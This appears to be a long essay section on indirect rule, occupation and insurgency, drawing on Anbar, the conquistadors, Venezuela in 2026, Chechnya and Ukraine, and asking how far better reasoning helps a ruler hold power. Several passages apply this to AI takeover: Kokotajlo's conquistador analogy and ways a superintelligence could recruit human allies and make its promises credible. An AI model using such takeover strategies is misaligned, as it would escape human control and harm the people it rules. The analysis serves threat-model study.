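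A better analyst might do this by combining clues. If two tests each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent people, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01 per cent of innocent people will fail both. That is the difference between the two columns, and an analyst who requires both tests misses only about one more insurgent in every hundred. But mistakes are often related. A taxi driver makes many calls, travels at night and knows people from every part of town, so he may fail both tests for the same innocent reason. A very good analyst would notice this and look for a clue that distinguishes bombers from taxi drivers.

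An analyst can use records to pick out an insurgent only if they contain a clue that distinguishes him from civilians. Suppose ten men in a village have the same pattern of calls and journeys, and one of them makes bombs. Any method that uses only those records must give all ten the same score, so even the best possible analyst who picks one has a one in ten chance of being right. A neighbour who saw shells in the bomb-maker's courtyard can name him.

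Even a vague tip can make the cruder test much more useful. If a caller says that five of the 500 adults in a village are insurgents, the test will flag about five insurgents and about five innocent people there. Each person flagged then has an even chance of being an insurgent, compared with 7 per cent for those flagged in the country as a whole. The tip improves the test's accuracy in that village more than much better software might have.

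A ruler can also collect more data, and AI surveillance may now record some of what only neighbours used to see. Insurgents will respond by leaving their phones at home and meeting indoors. A better reasoner could still work out which witnesses to approach, what they want and how to keep them safe. But the witnesses would decide whether to talk, and they may fear their neighbours more than the government.

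## Ruling through local partners

In 2006 a tribal sheikh in Anbar probably knew which of his neighbours made bombs, and he could put armed relatives on the roads. The nearest American battalion had neither that knowledge nor local men to post, but it had money, tanks and aircraft, and the sheikh needed help to beat his enemies.

*Indirect rule* means governing through local leaders and institutions that keep some power of their own. The outsider supplies force, money or status, and in exchange the local partner supplies local knowledge, staff, and the obedience of those who already follow him.

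The British East India Company, a trading firm, began its rule over Bengal through a local partner. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive persuaded Mir Jafar, who led the Bengal ruler's army, to change sides at the battle of Plassey. Mir Jafar got the throne, and the Company got a fortune in cash and later the right to collect the province's taxes. In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, who soon went to war with it.

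### Why these bargains break

A local partner has his own aims. He may denounce a business rival as an insurgent or spend the outsider's money on a private army. The outsider needs him because he knows things the outsider does not, and that same gap in knowledge makes it hard to catch him cheating.

The two sides also have trouble believing each other's promises. Suppose a partner's help is worth *v* to the ruler each month, after the ruler has paid for it, and *d* is the chance each month that the ruler will still need him the next. The future of the partnership is then worth

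*v* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

A selfish ruler keeps his promises to a partner only while the partnership is worth more to him than betrayal. Suppose *v* is 10 and he would gain 50 by betraying his partner. When *d* is 0.95, the partnership is worth 190 and he keeps his word, but if *d* falls to 0.8, it is worth only 40 and he breaks it. A partner who helps destroy a common enemy lowers *d*, because the ruler no longer needs him to fight that enemy.

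A fixed departure date makes this worse. In the last month, the ruler no longer needs the partner's future help, so he has no selfish reason to pay. The partner can foresee this, so he stops helping before that month begins. The previous month then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it. Real people often cooperate until quite near the end, but they start looking for other protectors.

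### Four failures in Anbar and a success

Anbar's tribes tried to change sides at least four times before they succeeded. Each time, the brutality of al-Qaeda in Iraq had alienated tribal leaders, who offered to defend their own communities in return for American or Iraqi government money. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) bases its account of these attempts largely on interviews with coalition officers.

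The Albu Nimr, a large and cohesive tribe, offered to work with the Americans in early 2004. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to them, while most troops in the province concentrated on Fallujah. Al-Qaeda counterattacked that summer and killed many tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In 2005 the Hamza Brigade, a tribal force near the Syrian border, asked for American help but got little, and it had lost its home town by September.

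That autumn the Americans organised some of its survivors and other recruits into the Desert Protectors, who eventually numbered about 1,000. The recruits had joined to guard their homes, but the coalition insisted that they serve wherever it sent them. About a third resigned over this, and the programme largely broke up.

The fourth attempt was the Anbar People's Council, which 17 tribal elders founded in late 2005. Many of its members were former insurgents, some angry that al-Qaeda had taken over their smuggling income. In January 2006 a bomb killed 70 people at a police recruitment drive. By the end of the month al-Qaeda had killed almost half the founding elders, and the Council had disbanded.

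In autumn 2006 Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha began the Anbar Awakening by making a similar deal in Ramadi, the provincial capital, with the American commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland. His tribe was smaller than the Albu Nimr and had a much narrower following than the Council. But MacFarland was already trying out the methods the whole army would adopt the next year, and his troops protected the tribesmen from counterattack.

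In early 2007 the American reinforcements, known as the surge, began moving into their small outposts under a new commander, General Petraeus. The Awakening spread well beyond Anbar. Local groups, many made up of former insurgents, signed on as "Sons of Iraq" for $300 a month per fighter. By the end of the year they had 100,000 members under more than 200 contracts. Insurgents still attacked them and killed Sattar with a bomb that year, but the movement survived.

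### Why did the violence fall?

About 1,700 Iraqi civilians died violently in May 2007. The toll was around 500 in December, and averaged around 200 a month from mid-2008 to mid-2011. American deaths fell from 126 to 23 a month between May and December 2007. Biddle and colleagues compared four explanations:

| Explanation | What ended the violence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sectarian cleansing | Militias had finished separating Sunnis from Shi'ites | Militias kept attacking after mixed areas had become Shi'ite |
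| Troops alone | More soldiers, living among residents, smothered the insurgency | Total forces grew by less than 15 per cent, for about a year |
| Awakening alone | Sunni insurgents changed sides | Earlier attempts to do so had collapsed |
| Troops and Awakening | Troops protected the defectors, who revealed the remaining insurgents | Hard to separate from other events of 2007 |

They used military records of 193,264 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008 and interviews with 70 coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90 per cent of the 2006 violence occurred.

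Sectarian cleansing does not explain where the violence declined. Much of it was in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni and so had no mixed population to separate. Violence also declined in Sunni areas eight months before it declined in mixed ones. In Baghdad, Sadr's militia, the Mahdi Army, drove Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods and then moved into purely Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had cleared perhaps half of a Sunni district that had held more than 1.5 million people, so it still had many potential targets when the killing subsided.

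To separate the effect of the troops from that of the Awakening, the researchers studied 38 areas, each assigned to one military unit, where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had formed. They expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of the area's worst month, then fitted one straight line to the three months before the group formed and another to the three months after. If troops alone were enough, violence should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq formed.

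On average, violence was falling by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8 afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Only three areas clearly supported the explanation that troops alone reduced the violence, and the other 11 were ambiguous. In parts of Diyala province, for example, violence fell without the Sons of Iraq, but only after about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops had moved in, a concentration the coalition could not have sustained across the country. At the earlier rate of decline, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last reinforcements left in July 2008.

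The Sunni insurgents' change of sides may have had more to do with Shi'ite rivals than with American pressure. Sunnis had better reason to fear the Mahdi Army, which was taking their neighbourhoods and would still be in Iraq after the Americans left. The timing also counts against the view that the extra troops convinced the insurgents they had lost, and that the Awakening was only a sign of the surge's success. When the Sons of Iraq formed, violence in these areas still averaged 97 per cent of its pre-surge level, and in half of them it was rising.

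Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, object that the study left out areas where no Sons of Iraq formed, as well as most of eastern Baghdad. They also dispute its use of straight lines, because violence rose and fell within each three-month period. They argue that in eight of the 24 areas counted as supporting the theory, violence was already declining and did not plunge when the Sons of Iraq appeared. Without those eight, 42 per cent of the 38 areas support the theory.

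They give more credit to the cease-fire that Sadr declared at the end of August 2007. Iraq Body Count's monthly total dropped from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. In a national survey taken just before the cease-fire, 11 per cent of Iraqis said security in the country had improved over the previous six months. Six months later, 36 per cent said the same.

Biddle and colleagues attribute the cease-fire to the combination. Once Sunni attacks on Shi'ites declined, they argue, Shi'ites had less need of a predatory militia, and the Americans had more troops free to fight it. That is plausible, but counts of attacks cannot establish Sadr's motives. Researchers also disagree about when the decline began. *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, uses the same kind of military records and finds that violence had generally peaked before the surge.

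The critics are right that areas without Sons of Iraq should have been included in the comparison, and exactly how much of the decline the Awakening produced is still unknown. The evidence that defectors needed protection is stronger, because it does not depend on the fitted lines. Al-Qaeda had broken up a larger movement in Anbar less than a year before Sattar's, which survived.

### Who would keep the promise after 2011

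The Sons of Iraq signed their contracts with American soldiers, and many of their leaders asked American commanders to keep the Iraqi army out of their areas. The commanders often agreed. But the Americans did not intend to stay, so someone else would eventually have to pay and protect these men.

In late 2008 the Shi'ite-led government of Nouri al-Maliki began to take over paying the Sons of Iraq and promised to find places in the security forces for about a fifth of them. In the same months Washington and Baghdad agreed that all American troops would leave by the end of 2011, so the Sons of Iraq knew when their protector would go. Maliki had reason to distrust armed men who had recently been fighting his government, and he hired them slowly.

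According to the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, Iraq drifted toward authoritarian rule under Maliki after the withdrawal, while al-Qaeda's violence returned to levels not seen for years. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, now calling itself the Islamic State, took Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul, a city of well over a million people, that June.

The usual explanation is that Maliki neglected and alienated the Sunnis who had changed sides. Whiteside (2016), in *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare*, attributes the outcome mostly to the insurgents. Between 2008 and 2013 they systematically assassinated Sunnis who worked with the government, while trying to win others back. Whiteside compares this with the Vietnamese communists' killing of village chiefs from 1959, which removed the people who linked the government to the villages. From the capital, such killings can look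 like blood feuds or banditry, and once an army's local partners are dead, it has no one left to tell it who the killers are.

The insurgents also attacked the partners' reputation. *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (Whiteside, 2018) describes a decade of propaganda meant to turn *Sahwa*, the Arabic word for the Awakening, into a term for traitors, so that no later Sunni rival could use it.

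Neglect and assassination probably reinforced each other. A sheikh whose government pays him late and will not send help is easier to kill, and his followers have less reason to avenge him. Whiteside relies partly on the Islamic State's own reports of its operations, which may be exaggerated, but al-Qaeda had already destroyed the People's Council in the same way.

The Americans might not have saved the bargain by staying. They could have gone on protecting the sheikhs, but few Iraqi politicians were willing to ask publicly for them to stay, and American troops could not have given Maliki a reason to want armed Sunni groups to survive.

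### The conquistadors and their allies

A conqueror who plans to stay can make longer-lasting promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, drew on three such conquerors in a short talk in 2020. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards and brought down the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Incas in the 1530s. A few years before Cortés landed, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

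*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (Kokotajlo, 2020) responds to the argument that a new AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined, because it would begin in one laboratory with little money and no army. The conquistadors had no such advantage. Their early guns took two minutes to reload, many of them gave up steel armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, and their enemies nearly wiped them out several times.

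Kokotajlo concludes, "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A conqueror does this partly by becoming a Schelling point, the option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Each victory makes him look more likely to win and brings him allies for the next battle. Native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

The growth depends on how many allies a victory brings and how many troops it ties down. Suppose each victory adds a share *a* to the army, and holding the new territory takes away a share *h*. After *n* victories the army available for the next battle is

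starting size × (1 + *a* − *h*)ⁿ

If *a* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.2, ten victories make the army almost 14 times as large, but if *h* is 0.6, they shrink it to about a third of its original size. A small force can therefore conquer an empire if each conquest yields more soldiers than it takes to hold.

One participant in the discussion after the talk doubted that this usually happens. He suggested that for about a generation a newly conquered region costs at least as much as it yields, because troops have to stay there and the residents do not readily become soldiers for their conqueror. Kokotajlo replied that in these cases the residents did readily become soldiers. Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring peoples immediately after defeating the Aztecs, and Afonso garrisoned his ports partly with local men. Kokotajlo added that there would have been no empires if ruling territory normally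 lost money.

The sceptic then asked why nobody had conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that an empire gets harder to hold together as it grows, because messages have to travel further, its people speak more languages, and the ruling group becomes less united once its enemies are weak and distant. Another participant noted that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation. In the formula, *h* rises as the empire grows, until further conquest adds nothing.

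Historians of the conquest complicate both positions. Another commenter cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to object to treating native peoples as a single group. They were many peoples, often hostile to one another, and each sought allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans and Cortés, for instance, used each other against the Aztecs. Restall also lists as a myth the belief that the Spanish completed the conquest within a few years.

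By the commenter's account, the Spanish did not at first speak the local languages, so after their victory they left most native rulers in place and took over the existing tribute and forced labour. In much of Mexico they replaced the Aztecs as the distant empire that collected it. Direct Spanish control took a very long time to develop, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Yet within a generation, long before it had direct control, Spain was extracting so much wealth from the Americas that it caused inflation in Europe.

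Restall ranks disease among the main causes of the Spanish victories, along with native disunity and steel weapons. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, before the Aztec capital fell, and an epidemic may have caused the succession war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro arrived. Disease does not explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as the Portuguese. However, Afonso mostly took ports, so his victories provide little evidence about ruling a large population inland.

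Three famous winners are also a biased sample. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered through the Americas and died of starvation or similar causes, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. His cases still show that a small force can take over an empire without outmatching it, which refutes the argument he was answering. They are much weaker evidence that such a force can soon control people's daily lives, and they can't be used to estimate how likely a typical attempt is to succeed.

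### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces entered Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him away to face narco-terrorism charges, but they did not dismantle his government. According to *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* (Seelke, 2026), a report written for Congress, his vice president and oil minister, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with American support. Washington chose her over the opposition leader María Corina Machado and over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 presidential election.

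This was almost the reverse of Bremer's policy in Iraq, where he had dissolved the army and purged the ruling party. In Venezuela, Maduro's party still runs the government, and Washington uses threats and rewards to direct it. President Donald Trump reportedly warned Rodríguez that she would suffer worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. She had good reason to believe the threat, since Maduro was in an American jail. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also said that sanctions could enforce her government's commitments.

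Washington has got much of what it wanted from the bargain. Seelke reports energy and military agreements with the acting government, and some members of Congress praise the Trump administration for getting that government to cut ties with American adversaries and open its economy. Trump's plan for the country runs from stabilisation through recovery to a democratic transition, but two massive earthquakes in June delayed talks with the opposition.

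Elections are the harder test, because Rodríguez, the local partner, could lose power. In September, more than eight months after Maduro's capture, Washington still considered Venezuela unready for them, Rey Maté (2026) reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in *Sin elecciones a la vista*. Machado returned from exile on 25 October and is pressing for a vote in 2027. American officials have spoken of late 2027 or early 2028 without setting a date. On 9 November Trump declared the United States totally in charge of Venezuela and said only that elections would happen at some point (Mendoza, 2026, *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela*). The following week, Mann (2026) reported in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* that Rodríguez had told The New Yorker she did not know whether she would run.

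Rodríguez can sign oil contracts and stay in office, but she may lose a fair election. Washington has no obvious way to guarantee her safety under a government led by Machado. Delaying the election may suit Washington too, since Seelke finds that the US has used its leverage mainly for stability and resource deals. It is therefore unclear whether Rodríguez is resisting American aims or carrying them out.

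So far, Venezuela suggests that an outside power can get major concessions from a state without occupying it, if that power can threaten the state's few top leaders. Trump's claim to be in charge goes beyond this evidence, since Venezuelan officials still make and enforce the rules. They have cooperated for less than a year, which is too short to show what they would do if Washington lost interest or demanded something they could not survive.

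### What better reasoning could add

A better reasoner might have written better terms for the Desert Protectors. Men who join to guard their homes will probably resign if posted elsewhere, and the Americans could have learned this by asking them. A clever ruler could also pay partners in instalments, keep several so that none becomes indispensable, and compare their reports to catch lies. These measures would help with the first weakness of indirect rule, which is that partners have their own aims.

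Choosing the right partner seems to have mattered less in Anbar. A shrewd analyst comparing the groups would probably have preferred the People's Council to Sattar's tribe, because the Council had far more support. But it collapsed in January 2006 because it lacked protection, and choosing a better sheikh would not have put more American troops on the streets of Ramadi.

Reasoning ability helps least with making promises believable. A persuasive ruler may talk a sheikh into a first agreement, but the sheikh will also ask what the ruler will gain by keeping it once al-Qaeda is gone. If the ruler will gain nothing, cleverness can make the problem worse. Cooperation unravels before a fixed departure date only when people think several steps ahead, and a partner has reason to suspect that a much cleverer ruler has already found a way out of the deal.

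Promises become believable when whoever makes them would lose by breaking them, or cannot break them. A ruler with hundreds of partners may keep his word to one because the others would see him break it. The same incentive could help a superintelligence that tried to recruit human allies. A ruler can also make his promises more believable by letting a partner stay armed, though the partner may later turn those weapons on him. An AI might also let its partners inspect its code or plans, which no human ruler can do with his own mind. The partners would still need to understand what they were reading and to know that the AI would not change it afterwards.

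## Why occupied people resist and how often control lasts

A foreign ruler can make a deal with sheikhs and generals, but most of the population has not agreed to it. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000, and by 1954 it had lost. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) points out that France still had plenty of men and weapons at home, but its government could no longer persuade the country to send them.

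People under foreign rule may resist because they object to foreigners governing them, expect the foreigners to leave, or care far more about the outcome than the foreigners do.

### Objecting to foreigners

Occupation gives groups that normally quarrel a common enemy. According to Mack, the first French reprisals in Algeria turned most of the population against France, which the militants had failed to do on their own.

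Resentment does not always lead to resistance. Mack notes that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe thought surrender was the better option until Germany began to lose the war. The communists who often led the resistance had less to lose by fighting, because surrender meant death for them. In Malaya, the insurgents were Chinese, and a deep division between them and the Malays prevented a common front against the British.

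Even liberated people can object to a foreign army. In 1945 American troops occupied both Japan, which they had just defeated, and southern Korea, which had just escaped decades of Japanese rule. Edelstein finds that the Japanese accepted the Americans more readily. Japan lay in ruins and needed help, while Korea had suffered relatively little damage in the war and wanted independence.

Such feelings are hard to measure during a war, since a villager who tells a stranger whether he supports the Taliban may be risking his life. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) therefore asked Afghans indirectly, using an endorsement experiment. In this kind of survey, interviewers ask everyone about the same policies but tell some people, chosen at random, that a particular group supports those policies. If approval is lower among people who are told that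 the Taliban support a policy, the difference measures how they feel about the Taliban. The researchers did the same for the foreign troops of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF).

A survey covered 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban insurgency was centred. Men harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more. Men harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF any more than before, and turned only slightly against the Taliban.

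An earlier draft, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), explains this by arguing that people judge their own group more leniently than outsiders. If a Taliban fighter kills a villager, the neighbours may think the war forced him to do it, but they take the same act by a foreign soldier as proof of what foreigners are like. A foreign ruler therefore loses more support from his own mistakes than he gains from his enemy's.

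ISAF seemed to win back some of the people it had harmed when it helped them afterwards, but it gave this help so haphazardly that few of the men surveyed had received any. The survey covered only men in Pashtun areas, and it measured support rather than compliance.

### Expecting the occupier to leave

People who cooperate with an occupier have to think about what will happen to them after it goes. Suppose a clerk gains 10 from working for the occupier if the insurgents never return, and loses 90 if they do. If *q* is the chance that they return, the job is worth taking only when

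10 × (1 − *q*) > 90 × *q*

which means that *q* must be below 10 per cent. An occupier can be winning and still fail to hire anyone, if people think there is a one in five chance that it will go home early.

Promising to stay, the obvious remedy, makes nationalists angrier. Edelstein finds that occupiers do better when people expect them to leave but have not been given a date. A credible deadline gives the occupier's opponents a reason to wait. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia gave NATO's force only 12 months, and the former enemies used the time to prepare for more fighting. People also learn to ignore promises to leave. Britain declared its intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 but did not leave until 1954.

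Edelstein thinks occupiers do better to hand back power in stages, as long as people cooperate. The Allies did this in Italy after 1943, returning the south to Italian administration as their armies moved north. Residents could see that cooperation brought self-government closer, and the Allies could still slow the process if they met resistance. This approach requires mutual trust between sides that have usually just been at war.

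### Caring more about the outcome

Mack's main argument is that the two sides had unequal stakes. Insurgents in Algeria or Vietnam could not invade France or the United States, so the outside power was never fighting for survival and could weigh the war against other priorities, such as schools and taxes. The insurgents were fighting an enemy who already occupied their country, so they committed everything they had to the war.

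The side that can bear more losses may win even if it loses nearly every battle. Suppose the outside power will give up after losing *A* soldiers, the insurgents will give up after losing *B* fighters, and the outside power kills *k* fighters for every soldier it loses. The outside power gives up first if

*k* < *B* / *A*

If an occupier will accept 50,000 deaths and the insurgents will accept a million, the occupier has to kill more than 20 insurgents for each soldier it loses to outlast them. At ten to one, it reaches its limit when the insurgents are only halfway to theirs. Better weapons and planning raise this ratio, *k*, but do little to change how much each side cares about the outcome.

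The United States never came close to using all its strength in Vietnam. Mack calculates that at the peak in 1968, its troops there made up less than 0.25 per cent of the American population. The communists' Tet offensive that year failed by the Americans' count of the dead, but it turned American politics against the war. President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again, and the government refused the army's request for 200,000 more men.

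France had a similar experience in Algeria. Its paratroopers destroyed the rebels' organisation in the city of Algiers, partly by widespread torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up within four years.

Mack built his argument mostly on wars that the insurgents won, so it explains how strong states lose without showing how often they do.

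### Twenty-four occupations

Edelstein's list of occupations since 1815 includes successes and failures. He counts an occupation as a success if it protected the occupier's interests long after it ended, and if the results were worth the cost. By this standard seven of the 24 succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. (His later book extends the list to 26 cases.)

| Occupations | Number | Success | Mixed | Failure |
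|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Residents and occupier feared the same foreign enemy | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Residents needed help to rebuild | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Promise to leave was credible | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise to leave was not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

These numbers are only suggestive, because there are so few cases and Edelstein himself judged both the conditions and the results. For example, nine of the 17 occupations meant to rebuild the country's politics and economy had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven meant only to keep it from being a threat. But occupiers may have chosen the more ambitious goal in the places they cared about most.

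Occupiers on this list often kept control even when the occupation is counted as a failure. Nine of the 13 failed occupations lasted ten years or more. Britain ran Egypt for 72 years, with fewer than 10,000 troops after the initial period, and the United States ran Haiti for 19 years with about 2,000. Edelstein counts both as failures because their results didn't justify the resources they took. The historian Niall Ferguson calls Egypt a success, since Britain kept the Suez Canal open and, in his view, improved Egyptians' lives. Some of the other long occupations involved little real control, such as Israel's 18 years of fighting with militias in Lebanon. Even so, the list is better evidence of whether occupation is worth the trouble than of whether a determined ruler can control a population.

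### West Germany and Japan

Six of the seven successes began between 1943 and 1945. The best known of these, West Germany and Japan, show that a foreign army can control a large, modern and recently hostile population, and even turn it into an ally.

Edelstein attributes this to unusual conditions. Both countries had suffered so much destruction that the old regimes had few defenders and people needed help to survive. Both also had educated workers and an industrial base, which made recovery cheaper for the occupier. Japan paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid.

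Above all, the occupiers and many residents feared the Soviet Union. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, next to the Soviet forces, "we could do no wrong", while Germans further away were more willing to criticise. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, thought American troops had saved his country from partition. He may have been wrong, since there is evidence that Stalin had already conceded Japan to the Americans. The belief still made the occupation easier, so a persuasive ruler might produce the same effect by exaggerating or inventing a threat.

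American policy helped too. In Japan the occupiers kept the emperor as a symbol and governed through the existing bureaucracy. In Germany they allowed a new federal government in 1949, three years before the occupation ended. During the war the army had set up schools at American universities to teach future administrators the languages, history and culture of both countries. Edelstein thinks these administrators were far better qualified than earlier ones, although many of them complained about their training. This is some evidence that knowledge improves an occupation.

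The same conditions were mostly absent in Iraq, where the main threats were internal and many residents saw no need for an occupation. But it is hard to say which condition mattered most in 1945, because they all occurred together. The Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War is a partial comparison. Many Germans there accepted the troops, and the promise to leave was credible, but there was no shared enemy. The occupiers disagreed about their aims and left early, and Germany became a threat again.

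### Two centuries of insurgencies

*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. In each, the rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle, including at least 100 on each side. A war counted as a government win if the government destroyed the rebels or ended the war without political concessions, and as a draw if a deal met some of the rebels' demands.

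Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. The win rate of other states fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, so the decline was not confined to great powers.

Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army got most of its food and fodder from the people around it, by purchase, requisition or theft. It was often brutal, but its soldiers had to deal with residents every day, and learned who was powerful, who hated whom and who might change sides. A modern army brings its supplies from home and lives on large bases. It has fewer infantry, because so many soldiers drive and repair vehicles, and it passes through villages without getting to know the residents. It therefore lacks the information it needs to tell insurgents from civilians.

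The timing gives the theory some support. Armies began using railways for supply before they had trucks, and those that used railways performed slightly worse than armies that relied wholly on foraging. More mechanised armies were also more likely to lose, as were occupiers and governments whose opponents had foreign help. Rough terrain made no difference.

But around the same time, nationalism spread, foreign sponsors armed rebels and outright conquest lost its legitimacy. Any of these changes, rather than the vehicles armies were acquiring, could have made governments lose more often. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, used new data on the years 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. Mechanised armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they cannot tell them from insurgents, though their other advantages could offset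 this. Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq and concluded that an army's equipment should always be considered together with how commanders use it. A mechanised unit can, for example, leave its vehicles and patrol on foot.

If Lyall and Wilson are even partly right, the features that help an army win a conventional war can make it worse at controlling a population. An army of machines could make this problem worse, unless the machines collect the information that soldiers used to pick up while buying food.

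### Governments imposed from outside

Some states try to avoid occupying a country by replacing its government and leaving. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases to see whether the countries became more democratic afterwards. This happened mainly where the country was already fairly rich, was not deeply divided and had some experience of representative government. Holding elections and setting up new institutions were not enough by themselves. Democratization is a demanding test, however. A new government can fail it and still control its people, and an outsider who only wants obedience may be content with a dictator.

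Bombing alone has an even worse record. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, partly to bring down the Islamic Republic, and on the first day Israel killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. By mid-July, according to Jackson's *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026), the regime was still in power and had made no major concessions on its nuclear programme. Jackson compares the war with five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East. He argues that leaders repeatedly assumed that military strength would produce the political result they wanted, and that removing the ruler would be enough.

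Removing the leader has so far worked much better in Venezuela than in Iran. Venezuela's surviving leaders preferred a bargain to a fight, and Iran's did not. A very good judge of character might have predicted this difference, but could not have made Iran's leaders more willing to give in.

### What the records leave out

States choose which countries to invade, and this distorts the success rates in both directions. Outsiders often overthrow governments in poor and divided countries, where any ruler would have trouble, so some of the failures that follow would probably have happened without an invasion. Leaders also avoid places they expect to be ungovernable, which may keep some failures out of the count. In 1991, for example, the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but did not go on to Baghdad, where an occupation might have failed.

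Lists of insurgencies have a larger gap, because they leave out every population that submitted. Suppose a conqueror takes 100 provinces. Hardly anyone fights back in 80 of them, but serious revolts break out in the other 20, and he defeats eight of those revolts. A researcher who studies only the revolts will report that the conqueror won 40 per cent of the time, although he controls 88 of the 100 provinces.

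The 40 per cent figure for great powers since the First World War describes what happens after a rebellion has already become large, so it cannot be used as the chance that a conqueror will keep what he takes. Edelstein's list leaves out rulers who meant to stay, and they are closer to the kind of ruler people fear an AI would be.

### Conquerors who meant to stay

Peter Liberman studied several of these rulers in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). His cases include Germany's conquests in both world wars, Japan's empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He argues that ruthless conquerors can make industrial societies produce for them, despite nationalism. People in such societies depend on wages, ration cards and electricity, which the conqueror can cut off, so most keep working in order to eat, and their work supports the conqueror. Police can also watch factories and cities more easily than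 scattered farms.

This is strong evidence against the idea that foreign rule always costs more than it yields, but it is limited. Germany's rule over most of Europe lasted five years or less, too short a time to show whether it could have continued. But Allied armies ended it, and local resistance could not have done so alone. Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted more than forty years and collapsed in 1989, after Moscow made clear that it would no longer send troops to save the local communist governments.

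Russia failed in its first attempt to control Chechnya and succeeded in its second. It invaded the breakaway republic in 1994 and withdrew in 1996 after rebels retook the capital, Grozny. Its army had already killed a great many civilians, so brutality did not prevent the defeat. Russia invaded again in 1999, with much more support from the Russian public, and destroyed much of Grozny. It then handed the republic to Akhmad Kadyrov, who had sided with the separatists in the first war. His militia recruited former rebels, and Moscow paid most of the republic's budget. After assassins killed him in 2004, his son Ramzan built a personal dictatorship. Russia declared its counter-terrorism operation over in 2009 and has kept control of Chechnya since.

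Russia gained control of Chechnya by combining terror with local partners, money and an evident intention never to leave. Lyall compared sweeps of Chechen villages by Russian soldiers with sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after the sweeps by Chechens. The Chechens knew whom to look for, and people believed their threats. Russia also put far more troops per resident into Chechnya than the Americans put into Iraq, and that ratio would be very hard to repeat in a country of 25 million people.

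In Ukraine, Russia has imposed control without first winning the conventional war. It invaded in February 2022, failed to take Kyiv and has fought the Ukrainian army since. In the parts of the south and east it captured, it installed officials, changed the school curriculum, routed internet traffic through Russian networks and made it hard to get a pension or medical care without a Russian passport. Its forces detained and tortured people they suspected of disloyalty. Residents have assassinated some of the officials and passed information to the Ukrainian army, but no uprising has dislodged the Russians.

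This is the reverse of Iraq, where the conventional victory came quickly and control did not follow. The case is unusual because many of the people most opposed to Russia have fled, and the front line keeps a huge army close by. Russia also claims these regions as its own, so residents have no promised withdrawal to wait for. In the city of Kherson, crowds protested in the first weeks of the occupation, until troops broke up the demonstrations. Russian control lasted until the Ukrainian army forced the Russians out that November. People came into the streets to cheer, having complied for months without accepting Russian rule.

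### Inability or restraint?

These cases suggest that many famous failures came from restraint. France had the military advantage in Algeria when it left, and the United States could have sent more men to Vietnam. Voters would not accept the sacrifices, and some objected to what their soldiers were doing. Writers quoted by Mack concluded that open societies are at a disadvantage in such wars because they allow dissent. Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Soviet troops crushed the opposition, seem to support this.

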